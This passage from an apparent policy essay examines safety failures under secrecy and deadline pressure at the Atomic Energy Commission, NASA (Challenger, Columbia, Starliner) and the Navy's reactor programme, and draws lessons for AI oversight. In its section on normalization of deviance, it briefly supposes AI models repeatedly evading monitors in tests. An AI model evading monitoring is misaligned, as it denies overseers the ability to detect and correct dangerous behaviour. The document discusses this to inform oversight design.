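To prepare for the insurance law, the Commission asked Brookhaven, one of its national laboratories, how much harm a reactor accident could do. The resulting report, WASH-740, estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause about $7 billion in damage. In that scenario, half the radioactive fission products escaped from a reactor 30 miles from a major city.

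Nobody knew how likely this was. The experts willing to guess put the chance at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year. The report, which the Commission published in 1957, said these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". It also calculated that if there were 100 reactors, the most pessimistic guess was right and each accident killed 3,000 people, the expected toll would be three deaths a year, or about one chance in 50 million for each American.

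The Commission behaved differently when Holifield's questions led to an update in 1964. Officials had expected the findings to improve, but they got worse, according to Walker (1992) in *Containing the Atom*. Reactors had become several times larger, and the Brookhaven scientists would not assume that untested safety systems would work. One of their early estimates was 45,000 deaths. They also calculated that radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

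Officials hoped that a study of probabilities would make these figures less frightening. A consulting firm looked at 1,500 reactor-years of operation and could say with 95 percent confidence only that the annual risk of a catastrophe was no more than one in 500 per reactor. The consultants believed the real risk was lower, but the record was too short to show it. Even if the true risk were one in 500, there would be about a 5 percent chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe.

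The Commission needed a frightening worst case to justify renewing the insurance law, but feared that opponents of nuclear power would use the same numbers. Its staff showed the drafts to an industry committee, which urged them to withhold the details. One commissioner, John Palfrey, objected that the Commission was prepared to expose whole cities to a risk that it considered "not small enough for the reactor manufacturers or operators to assume". He lost the argument, and in June 1965 the Commission sent Congress a two-page letter that acknowledged damage could be "substantially more" than in the earlier study but gave no figures.

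Palfrey then helped to hide the work. When David Pesonen, a campaigner against a planned reactor in California, asked for the report, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". This could be defended as literally true because the drafts had never become a final report. The Commission released the papers in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

Walker thinks engineers lost little from the delay because the update contained no major technical discovery. He still concludes that the Commission's commitment to nuclear development damaged its work as a regulator. The public lost the chance to question the estimates while the Commission was considering whether to allow reactors in cities.

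### Fallout and experiments on patients

The openness that Anderson won in 1957 applied to power reactors, but the Commission's weapons work stayed much harder to examine, even when civilians were exposed to it.

The Commission began testing nuclear weapons in Nevada in 1951. In the spring of 1953, ranchers who had grazed their flocks near the test site lost more than 4,000 sheep. Some government veterinarians suspected that radiation had contributed, but the Commission publicly ruled it out. The ranchers sued, and in 1956 a federal judge in Utah, Sherman Christensen, found for the government.

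Christensen reexamined the case because of documents that surfaced in 1979. In 1982 he ruled that government officials had deceived his court by withholding evidence and pressuring witnesses. An appeals court decided that the evidence did not prove fraud, and its ruling stood. What killed the sheep remained disputed. The ranchers had, however, argued their original case without documents that the government had.

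People living downwind also sued. In 1984 another Utah judge found that the government had been negligent in monitoring fallout and warning residents, and awarded damages in ten of 24 test cases, most of them involving fatal cancers. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987 because the law protects many government policy decisions from lawsuits. Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990.

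The Commission also interpreted radiation research for the president. When a committee of outside scientists reported in June 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) wrote to Eisenhower "by way of reassurance", complaining of misleading headlines and quoting a passage that described the dose from fallout as small. The quotation may have been fair, but the reassurance came from the agency that ran the tests.

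The Commission had also inherited records of the plutonium injections that wartime doctors gave to hospital patients. In April 1947 one of its officers, Colonel O. G. Haywood, instructed staff at Oak Ridge to withhold documents about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" and to classify them as secret. He did not mention any danger to national security.

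Haywood's memo became public in 1994, after President Clinton appointed an advisory committee to investigate government radiation experiments. The committee reported in 1995 that officials had kept the injections secret because they feared embarrassment and legal claims. It also found that the Commission's general manager had set rules in 1947 requiring patients' consent, but there was little sign that many researchers had heard of them. Most of the experiments the committee studied used small doses of radioactive tracers that were unlikely to have caused physical harm. Secrecy made it very hard for patients who had received something more dangerous to find out, and for other doctors to object.

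### Gofman and Tamplin

In 1963 the Commission set up a programme at its Livermore weapons laboratory to study how radioactivity affects people. It hired John Gofman, a chemist and physician, to run the programme. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, led one of its research groups.

In 1969 the Commission welcomed Tamplin's help against a critic, the physicist Ernest Sternglass, who had claimed that fallout had killed 375,000 American infants. Sternglass assumed that without fallout, infant mortality would have kept falling at its 1935 to 1950 rate. Two British scientists, both frequent opponents of the Commission, pointed out that projecting the same trend backwards implied that every American infant had died less than a century earlier. Tamplin attributed most of the deaths to poverty and other causes, and thought Sternglass had exaggerated the effect of fallout at least a hundredfold. But his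 own upper estimate was 4,000 infant deaths from fallout. The head of the Commission's biology division urged him to leave that estimate out of the article and send it to a more technical journal. Tamplin refused and published the estimate alongside his criticism of Sternglass.

Gofman and Tamplin then turned to nuclear power. They calculated that if every American received the maximum average dose the government allowed, 0.17 rads a year, there would be 17,000 more cancers annually. They wanted the limit cut by 90 percent. The Commission's scientists objected that the limit applied at a power station's boundary, so the whole population could never receive that dose. One commissioner, Theos Thompson, estimated that all the nuclear plants operating, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra cancer a year.

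Gofman and Tamplin were estimating the harm the rules permitted, and Thompson the harm that power stations would actually do, so their figures conflicted less than they seemed to. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that the permitted dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000, and judged the limit unnecessarily high. By then Gofman and Tamplin had raised their estimate to 32,000 cancers. They probably overestimated the risk, but they were right that the limit needed to come down.

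The commissioners decided in 1969 not to restrict what Gofman and Tamplin published, and to let other scientists criticize them instead. Livermore's managers were less tolerant. Roger Batzel, an associate director, pressed Tamplin to revise a conference paper that called for a halt to new nuclear plants. Walker calls this censorship indefensible, though he notes that the final paper was still forceful. The laboratory later took away most of Tamplin's research staff. He and Gofman considered this a reprisal, which the laboratory denied. Commission staff also drafted a paper on the pros and cons of taking "definitive action" against the two men. Gofman's own conduct worsened the quarrel. He called one scientist who disagreed with him an idiot, and told an audience that there was not "a shred of honesty" in any Commission official.

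Meanwhile, the Commission's regulatory staff were privately proposing tighter limits than Gofman and Tamplin had asked for. The commissioners approved them as design targets, but the Joint Committee objected and the Commission backed down. The Joint Committee had forced the agency to be more open in 1957, when Anderson was feuding with Strauss. But it was also eager for nuclear power to succeed, so it could not be relied on to favour safety.

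### The core cooling hearings

If a large pipe in a reactor breaks, cooling water escapes and the fuel can melt even after the chain reaction stops. Emergency systems are supposed to flood the core before that happens. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water flowed out through the break. The Commission issued interim rules for these systems in June 1971 and opened a public hearing on the rules the following January.

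Ford and Kendall (1974), who took part in the hearing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the Commission, point out that all the members of the hearing board were Commission employees. The Commission's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers and 18 utilities faced a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. Some of the most damaging evidence came from the Commission's own laboratories. Philip Rittenhouse, a fuel specialist at Oak Ridge, testified that he doubted the rules, and named more than two dozen other experts in the nuclear programme who had reservations. William Cottrell, who ran nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, also doubted that the interim rules were adequate, although he had complained in the 1960s that Brookhaven's accident estimates were too pessimistic.

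The outside advisers would not testify at the hearing. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, Siess (1972) told the Commission's chairman that the advisory committee would make its advice public only in written consensus reports. The public had been able to read such reports since 1957 but still could not question members about the sort of disagreement Brooks had described in private. Cross-examination brought out much more from the Oak Ridge scientists, whose individual doubts had not previously been on the public record.

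After more than a year of argument, the regulators filed the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). That December the commissioners tightened the rules, lowering the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. They refused to shut down or reduce the power of twenty existing reactors, and a federal court later found this reasonable, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). Larger tests after 1978 suggested that emergency cooling worked better than the critics had feared, but the scientists who doubted it in 1972 were right that the Commission lacked the evidence to be confident at the time.

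### What Congress split and what it left alone

By then few people outside the Commission trusted it to do both jobs. The oil crisis of 1973 also gave Congress a reason to combine the government's scattered energy research in a single agency. President Ford signed the law that broke up the Commission on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, with nearly 2,000 staff. More than 6,000 others went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

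The 1974 law gave the weapons plants to the development agency, so the officials responsible for producing weapons went on judging whether production was safe. In 1954 Congress had required licences for private reactors but exempted plants that worked for the Commission, so the Commission's regulators had never licensed a weapons plant. The 1974 law transferred their existing powers to the new regulator and added authority over a few government facilities, such as demonstration power reactors. Its supporters were thinking mainly about energy supplies and nuclear power stations.

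A similar gap could easily appear in AI law. Congress might create a strong regulator for models that companies sell but exempt those the government builds or uses for defence. If the most capable models were exempt, they would get the least independent scrutiny.

Rocky Flats, near Denver, shows what the nuclear exemption allowed. The plant made plutonium bomb cores from 1952. A fire in 1957 burned through filters meant to keep plutonium out of the air, and nearby residents learned little about it. After a second major fire in 1969, Edward Martell, a chemist in Boulder, and some colleagues tested soil outside the fence and found plutonium. The Commission then investigated and traced most of it to leaking drums of contaminated oil.

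The 1974 reform changed little at Rocky Flats. The Department of Energy still both set production targets for its contractor, Rockwell, and oversaw safety at the plant. The department maintained that the main federal law on hazardous waste did not apply to its weapons plants. A court rejected that position in 1984 in a case about Oak Ridge. In June 1989, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats to look for environmental crimes. Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten offences in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, and the plant never made plutonium cores again. Rockwell argued that the department had known about its practices, but prosecutors charged no officials.

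The raid was possible because the investigators answered to other agencies and could enforce a law that the Department of Energy did not control. Congress had also created a safety board for the weapons plants in 1988, though the board could only make recommendations.

### Separating the mandate from the secrecy

The time it took for the public to see what officials had withheld differed greatly between the civilian and weapons programmes.

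| What officials withheld | Programme | Delay before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers' letter on the Fermi reactor | Civilian | Four months, in 1956 |
| Update to WASH-740 | Civilian | About eight years, to 1973 |
| Veterinarians' early suspicions about the Utah sheep | Weapons | About 26 years, to 1979 |
| Haywood's memo on human experiments | Weapons | 47 years, to 1994 |

Four cases are too few to establish a firm rule, and the table includes only documents that have been found. But the two civilian cases show that an agency promoting a technology may hide unwelcome findings even when it has no military secrets to protect. The dual mandate best explains these two cases. Vance said openly that he did not want to delay the programme, and the officials handling the WASH-740 update discussed how the numbers would affect the industry.

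The mandate explains less about Haywood's memo, because an organization with no industry to promote might also fear lawsuits from patients it had injected with plutonium. Haywood could use classification to avoid them, and nobody outside could easily challenge his decision. Secrecy probably did more than the mandate to prolong the embarrassment, which lasted decades but might otherwise have lasted months.

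Neither explanation implies that the Commission was indifferent to science. It paid for the Brookhaven study, Gofman and Tamplin's research and the Oak Ridge experts who contradicted the Commission. Splitting the agency did not remove every pressure on its regulators. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had inherited many of its predecessor's staff.

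Someone at the Commission often recognized the problem, and the outcome depended heavily on who else heard about it. Murray was outvoted on the Fermi reactor, but he had told a senator who had the power to change the law. Palfrey made the better argument about WASH-740 only to his fellow commissioners, and within months he told Pesonen that there was no report.

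## Is deadline pressure the deeper cause? NASA's accidents

NASA, the American space agency, worked far more openly than the Atomic Energy Commission. Television networks broadcast its launches, and Congress and reporters could follow most of its work. It still lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts, and both times engineers had raised concerns about the danger before the crew died. If these accidents resemble the failures of secret programmes, secrecy cannot fully explain those failures.

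### The night before Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the ground. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in sections and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping. After several flights, engineers found that gas had burned a ring or left soot behind it. From December 1982, NASA classed the seal as a part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, new damage led Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, to impose a launch constraint in July 1985, a formal bar on flying until the problem was resolved. He then waived it six times in a row. The officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

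On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at Challenger's launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. On that flight, a year before, gas had got past the first O-ring and left the grease between it and the second "black just like coal". Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that rubber hardens in the cold and then seals a gap more like a brick than a sponge. That evening Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, advised NASA on a conference call not to launch below 53°F.

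Mulloy rejected the reasoning and complained that he might have to wait until April to launch. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled", but he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75 degrees. NASA asked Boisjoly for figures to support his fears, and he had none beyond the charts he had already shown.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior manager, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

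Lund later testified that he had always had to prove to NASA that the boosters were ready, but that evening he was trying to prove that they would fail, and could not. Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out at the hearing that nobody could have proved it, because five of the six joints held. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from the earlier flights to estimate at least a 13 percent chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31 degrees. A launch at that risk would still succeed up to seven times in eight, so managers who required proof of failure before calling off a launch would nearly always go ahead.

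The engineers could have made a better case with the data they had. The discussion that night concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. Counting the undamaged flights as well shows that all four launches with joints at 63 degrees or colder had damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. A longer discussion, or one with a statistician on the call, might have revealed this pattern.

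### How much the schedule explains

NASA was in a hurry. It had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. Boisjoly thought his managers were under great pressure to launch. But Mason told investigators that the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him. NASA had also called off the launch that same day because of crosswinds.

The crosswind decision suggests that deadline pressure has more effect where there is no fixed limit. NASA had a fixed wind limit at the launch site, and when the wind exceeded it, managers accepted another day's delay. NASA had no such limit for cold O-rings, so the engineers had to persuade managers to delay. The formal constraint on the seals did not help them, because the man who had to deliver the boosters could waive it himself.

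Poor communication also contributed to the disaster. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, told the commission that he had decided not to inform his superiors of the dispute. The commission thought it highly unlikely that his superiors would have launched if they had known all the facts. No security rule stopped Reinartz from telling them, yet they were as uninformed as the Army officers at Oak Ridge.

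Openness did help after the accident. According to the Online Ethics Center, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the commission about the telephone conference. The public could read the participants' testimony within five months, whereas the records of the wartime plutonium injections took decades to become public.

The commission also found that managers and engineers disagreed widely about the shuttle's reliability. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report, Feynman wrote that working engineers estimated the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 flights, while managers estimated it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He concluded that managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy" (quoted in Motherboard's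 *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*).

The engineers' estimates were much closer. The shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011, and two flights ended in disaster, or about one in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more flights would have been less than one in a million. An outsider who heard only from managers would have been badly misled, even though the engineers' figures weren't classified.

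### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a less accusing explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that the managers had broken no rules and had believed the joint was safe. Their standard had shifted over several years. The original design was meant to keep all gas away from the O-rings. When gas damaged one, engineers investigated, found that the joint had still sealed, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. They then compared later damage with the damage they had already accepted, and every safe landing seemed to confirm their judgment.

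Vaughan called this normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because no disaster has yet followed. She also described "structural secrecy", in which the way an organization divides work and shortens reports can hide a danger without anyone intending to. Feynman had noticed the same drift in NASA's flight reviews, where standards often developed "a gradually decreasing strictness".

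Boisjoly's testimony supports part of her account, because it shows that even the strongest dissenter had accepted some of the deviance. The chart he showed that night also gave the reasons for continuing to fly with damaged seals, and he had been comfortable with that at temperatures for which he had data.

But the theory explains the years before the launch better than the final evening. Boisjoly had warned Lund in a memo six months earlier that people could die because of the seals, so the danger did not seem normal to Boisjoly. The managers heard a clear objection, initially agreed with it and then changed their minds. The Rogers Commission also found that as the joint problems got worse, NASA played them down in management briefings, which is harder to excuse as an honest change of standard. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the commission's harsher interpretation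 has dominated discussion of the accident.

The label "normalized deviance" is also easy to apply in hindsight. People who build a new machine have to accept some anomalies, and most of these never kill anyone. The idea is more useful to a safety team that writes down in advance which result would make it stop. An AI lab might see its models repeatedly evade monitors in tests without causing any real-world harm. Its staff could reasonably conclude that the tests exaggerate the danger, or they could be repeating NASA's mistake. A threshold set beforehand would help only if the people under deadline pressure could not change it.

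### The foam that hit Columbia

The shuttle's design requirements said that no insulating foam should come off the external fuel tank and hit the shuttle. Pieces did on most flights, damaging the tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry. NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem to fix between flights. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of one shuttle's boosters, and managers kept flying while engineers investigated.

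Two flights later, on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam about the size of a suitcase struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers saw the impact on film but could not tell how much damage it had done, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later counted three requests for images. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures and found nobody who would claim one, and NASA withdrew the request. Rodney Rocha, an engineer leading the damage assessment, drafted an email calling the decision wrong and close to irresponsible, but did not send it.

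Without pictures, the engineers relied on a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller. The model predicted serious damage to the tiles, but they discounted this because it usually overestimated damage. The foam had actually hit the harder front edge of the wing and made a hole in it. On 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven. The board concluded that if NASA had found the hole early in the flight, another shuttle might have been able to rescue them.

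The board blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam. Over about a decade, the shuttle programme had lost some 40 percent of its purchasing power. Managers were working towards 19 February 2004, the launch date for an important section of the International Space Station, and headquarters gave them a screensaver that counted down to it. Declaring foam a threat to the crew would have put that date at risk. The safety staff were poorly placed to press the issue, because the programme they were supposed to check paid for much of their work. The board contrasted this with the Navy's nuclear and submarine programmes.

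Once again, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, this time without the pictures that might have proved it. The similarity to Challenger is the best evidence that an organization can ignore safety warnings even when secrecy plays little part. But the board found that nobody in the mission's chain of command was cleared to know what the country's spy satellites could see. That may have made it easier to dismiss the pictures as useless, though the board also found no sign that anyone had tried to find out how good they would be.

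### A damaged shuttle on a secret flight

An earlier mission shows how secrecy can add to the problem. Atlantis flew for the Defense Department from 2 to 6 December 1988, on the second shuttle flight after Challenger. NASA's mission page, *STS-27*, still lists the launch weight and orbital altitude as "Classified".

Debris from a booster had hit Atlantis during launch. The astronauts inspected the shuttle's right side with a camera on its robot arm and saw what looked like hundreds of damaged tiles. The commander, Robert Gibson, reported this to the ground. Because the mission was secret, the crew had to encrypt their pictures and send them over a slow link, so the images arrived grainy. AmericaSpace's *‘Dying All Tensed-Up’* (2018) recounts that controllers judged from these images that the damage was not severe, and assumed the astronauts had misread what they saw.

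Atlantis landed safely. Inspectors then found more than 700 damaged spots and one missing tile. A metal plate beneath the missing tile may have kept the heat from burning through.

This comes close to a natural experiment. The agency, the vehicle and the kind of danger were much the same as in 2003, but here the crew did take pictures, and secrecy degraded the images. The recent loss of Challenger had also given managers good reason to take a warning seriously. Still, secrecy does not explain why controllers trusted a bad picture over the astronauts' description. Much of the story comes from the crew's recollections. Better images also might not have saved the crew if the damage had been worse, because they carried no tile repair kit.

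On both flights, people on the ground had to judge damage they could not see properly. Columbia's managers turned down better evidence, and security rules degraded the evidence from Atlantis. A classified AI project could create the same problem by giving its safety reviewers heavily edited records of a model's behaviour. The reviewers might then conclude that staff who had watched the model directly were overreacting.

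### What NASA changed

NASA's oldest outside check, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, predates both shuttle accidents. Congress created it in 1968 to advise NASA's administrator, after the Apollo 1 launch pad fire killed three astronauts, according to NASA. The panel could recommend changes but not order them. All its members resigned in September 2003, after critics said it had become ineffective. Congress kept the panel and required a yearly report on whether NASA was following the Columbia board's recommendations, as NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)* explains.

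The board wanted an independent technical authority made up of engineers who could refuse a waiver or a launch and did not depend on the programme for money or promotion. Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint. NASA created a version of this authority after the accident, and in 2003 it set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists run their own tests on problems from across the agency.

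The new arrangements were publicly tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to endorse the next shuttle launch because foam might still break off part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the danger was mainly to the shuttle, since the crew could shelter at the space station if the heat shield was damaged. Scolese and O'Connor accepted this, and the flight succeeded. Griffin could still choose to take the risk, but unlike his predecessors in 1986, he knew who disagreed and why.

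### Starliner

When NASA retired the shuttle, it hired companies to carry its astronauts to the space station. In 2014 it gave Boeing a fixed-price contract worth $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth $2.6 billion, so that it would have a second spacecraft if one was grounded. SpaceX began flying crews in 2020. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, had thruster failures on two uncrewed test flights, and NASA accepted the risk that thrusters would fail again.

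In June 2024 Starliner took Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams towards the station. Five thrusters failed as it approached, and the capsule temporarily could not move forward. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters and the crew docked safely. After three months of tests and argument, NASA brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts came home with SpaceX in March 2025.

The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes at length from NASA's investigation of Boeing's Starliner capsule, published in February 2026. Staff described shouting in meetings and leaders who seemed to be lobbying for the spacecraft. One compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. This reversal of the burden of proof had also appeared in 1986 and 2003, and in 2024 it happened under rules written to prevent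 it. Michael Roberto (2026), who had earlier studied how an organization plays down ambiguous threats, saw many of the same problems in Starliner.

The schedule contributed. The launch date kept slipping a little at a time, so the programme spent 41 months of the five years before the flight within six months of a planned launch, and staff could be in the final rush for years. But the investigators gave three other root causes: NASA's hands-off approach to the contractor, Boeing's weak systems engineering, and a culture that accepted more risk to have two successful providers. NASA admitted that the goal of having two providers had influenced its engineering decisions. The journalist Joey Roulette reported that officials were also reluctant to challenge Boeing because they feared it might leave the programme.

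This evidence points to a wider pressure than a deadline, because people who need a programme to continue have a reason to accept risk even when no launch date is close. *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote to staff that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds". He also said that NASA had supervised Boeing too lightly to understand the spacecraft it was certifying. A government that controlled an AI lab only through contracts could likewise end up responsible for a danger it didn't know enough to judge.

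Even so, NASA was cautious with the astronauts and brought Starliner back without them. On its way down, the capsule lost another thruster, and one more failure would have killed anyone aboard. The engineers who doubted Starliner had three months to make their case, compared with Boisjoly's one evening, because Wilmore and Williams could wait at the station. SpaceX also gave NASA another way to bring them home. Wanting two providers had encouraged NASA to take risks with Starliner, but having the second one let it refuse a dangerous flight. A merged AI project would have no such alternative if its only model seemed unsafe.

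Starliner has not yet carried another crew. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that NASA expected Starliner to be ready for a cargo flight by December 2026 but not to carry astronauts until 2028. Much of the technical material in the published investigation is blacked out, partly to protect Boeing's commercial secrets, so outsiders cannot fully check the diagnosis.

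### The panel's latest warnings

The safety panel's annual report for 2025 criticized NASA for not declaring a mishap while Starliner was still in space. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* quotes the panel calling this "a diffusion of safety accountability", which left staff unsure who could make decisions. NASA gave the flight its most serious mishap classification, Type A, twenty months after the thrusters failed. The panel wants a rule requiring NASA to declare such mishaps promptly.

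The panel also worried about the reforms that followed Columbia. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) lists the panel's conditions for a working technical authority: independence from cost and schedule, consistent standards, enough resources and lasting support from leaders. Budget cuts threaten at least the resources. People left NASA in 2025 "at a rate not seen in years", and the panel expected about 15,000 to remain by the end of 2026, the fewest since 1960. The formal authority to refuse a launch still exists, but using it well requires experienced engineers.

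The panel may have influenced Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Its report concluded that the Artemis III landing could not be done with appropriate margins of safety because it combined too many untried steps. Two days later, NASA announced changes to the programme that turned Artemis III into a practice docking in Earth orbit, though Isaacman suggested that the timing was a coincidence.

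NASA then moved the landing to Artemis IV, along with much of the risk. Smith (2026), in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*, reports that in October the panel was preparing to ask NASA to re-examine that mission too. The landers need refuelling in space, which nobody has yet demonstrated with their very cold propellants. NASA requires one uncrewed landing followed by an engine restart, but no test of taking off from the Moon and returning to orbit. The mission is planned for 2028, and Isaacman is determined to land astronauts before China does and before President Trump leaves office in January 2029.

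## Secret programmes that kept strict safety discipline

The US Navy provides the best counterexamples to the claim that classified state work has to be unsafe. It has run more than 200 nuclear reactors, mostly in secret, and has never had a reactor accident. It has also lost far fewer submarines since 1963, when it changed how it checks them. NASA, which worked in public, lost two shuttles. The record on American nuclear weapons is more mixed. Engineers at a secret laboratory found serious faults in the weapons, then spent 16 years trying to get officials to act.

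### Rickover's reactors

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, founded the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program in 1948 and ran it for 34 years. The programme, usually called Naval Reactors, designs and tests the Navy's reactors, trains the people who operate them and disposes of the used fuel. At the end of 2025 its reactors powered 69 submarines, 12 aircraft carriers and three training ships (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes*). The programme counts more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025), where one reactor-year is one reactor in service for a year.

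With no accidents in that time, we can be 95 percent confident that the annual risk is below about one in 2,500 per reactor. That is a much stronger result than the Atomic Energy Commission's consultants could offer in the 1960s, but it does not prove the reactors meet the one-in-10,000 standard regulators apply to large core meltdowns.

Naval Reactors must have been doing something differently, because secrecy and military discipline alone don't produce such a safety record. In 1961, an accident at SL-1, an Army reactor in Idaho, killed its three operators. That same year, a coolant leak on the Soviet submarine K-19 gave eight of its crew fatal doses of radiation.

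NASA (2003) examined how Naval Reactors kept strict safety discipline, in a study that began before the Columbia accident. Naval Reactors officials helped write and check the description of their own programme, so it is probably flattering in places. The study describes an organization that puts great effort into choosing and training people. Crews get more than a year of teaching and practice before they qualify. The director personally interviews every officer who applies to operate a reactor, and Admiral William Houston told the Senate that he still interviews hundreds of candidates (*Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2026).

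Rickover wanted one identifiable person to be responsible for each decision. "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished," he said of responsibility. Engineers have to treat their recommendations as their responsibility for the rest of their careers, and they write down their reasons so that their successors don't remove a safeguard without knowing its purpose.

Staff also report very small faults. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports from the programme's nine land-based reactors. Most were about things like blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes during training. The programme's theory is that correcting many small faults prevents a few large ones. Routinely reporting small faults also makes staff less likely to hesitate over whether a problem is worth mentioning.

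Bad news can reach the director in several ways. Heads of field offices write to the director every two weeks, and captains at sea write every three months. If engineers cannot agree on a technical decision, the objectors write a dissent and the director hears both sides. At NASA in 1986, by contrast, Stanley Reinartz could keep the argument about Challenger's O-rings from his superiors just by not reporting it.

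### One director for building and safety

When Rickover left in 1982, President Reagan set out the programme's structure in Executive Order 12344 so that it would not depend on one man. The order puts one director in charge of the programme in both the Navy and the Energy Department (Reagan Library, 1982). The director must have technical experience of naval nuclear propulsion and serves for eight years, far longer than most military appointments. He reports directly to the head of the Navy, and to the Secretary of Energy through an assistant secretary. If one department pressed him to take a risk, he could appeal to the other.

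The secretaries of the two departments can end his term early only if both agree. This protection is weaker than it looks because both secretaries work for the president. But Congress has given the order the force of law. The current provision, in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), keeps it in force "until changed by law", so a president cannot revoke it alone.

The order makes the director responsible for both building the reactors and their safety, a dual mandate much like the one that damaged the Atomic Energy Commission's judgement. NASA found that the reactor safety section has no special veto. It is one of about 25 sections, and the director settles its disputes the same way as any other section's.

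This most likely worked because an accident would have hurt the programme more than a delay would. Nuclear-powered warships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 foreign countries and dependencies, and a release of radiation in one harbour could close many others to them. The Commission, by contrast, was promoting reactors that other people would own and operate, and its officials thought frightening safety findings were the greater threat to the industry.

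The programme also has some outside checks. Most of its technical requirements are classified, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee, which objected to the Fermi reactor in 1956, review the safety analyses of new designs. The Navy publishes its releases of radioactivity every year. Mueller and colleagues put the long-lived gamma radioactivity released within 12 miles of shore at less than 0.002 curies a year since 1971, and the Environmental Protection Agency's own surveys of American harbours agreed with the Navy's results. Scientists can test harbour mud without a clearance, but it is hard to think of an equivalent check for a secret AI model, whose faults might leave no trace outside the building until they did serious harm.

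### What the Navy changed after Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows exactly why, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*.

The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. At its last overhaul, the shipyard used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, but only where this would not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those tested were substandard. If the rest were no better, the submarine went to sea with more than 400 bad joints. The Navy believes that at least one joint gave way and that salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. Ice then blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks, so the submarine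 could not rise.

The Navy had therefore found a warning sign but limited its search for more to keep to its schedule. After the loss, it quickly restricted the depth of all its submarines and, within two months, set up a certification programme called SUBSAFE.

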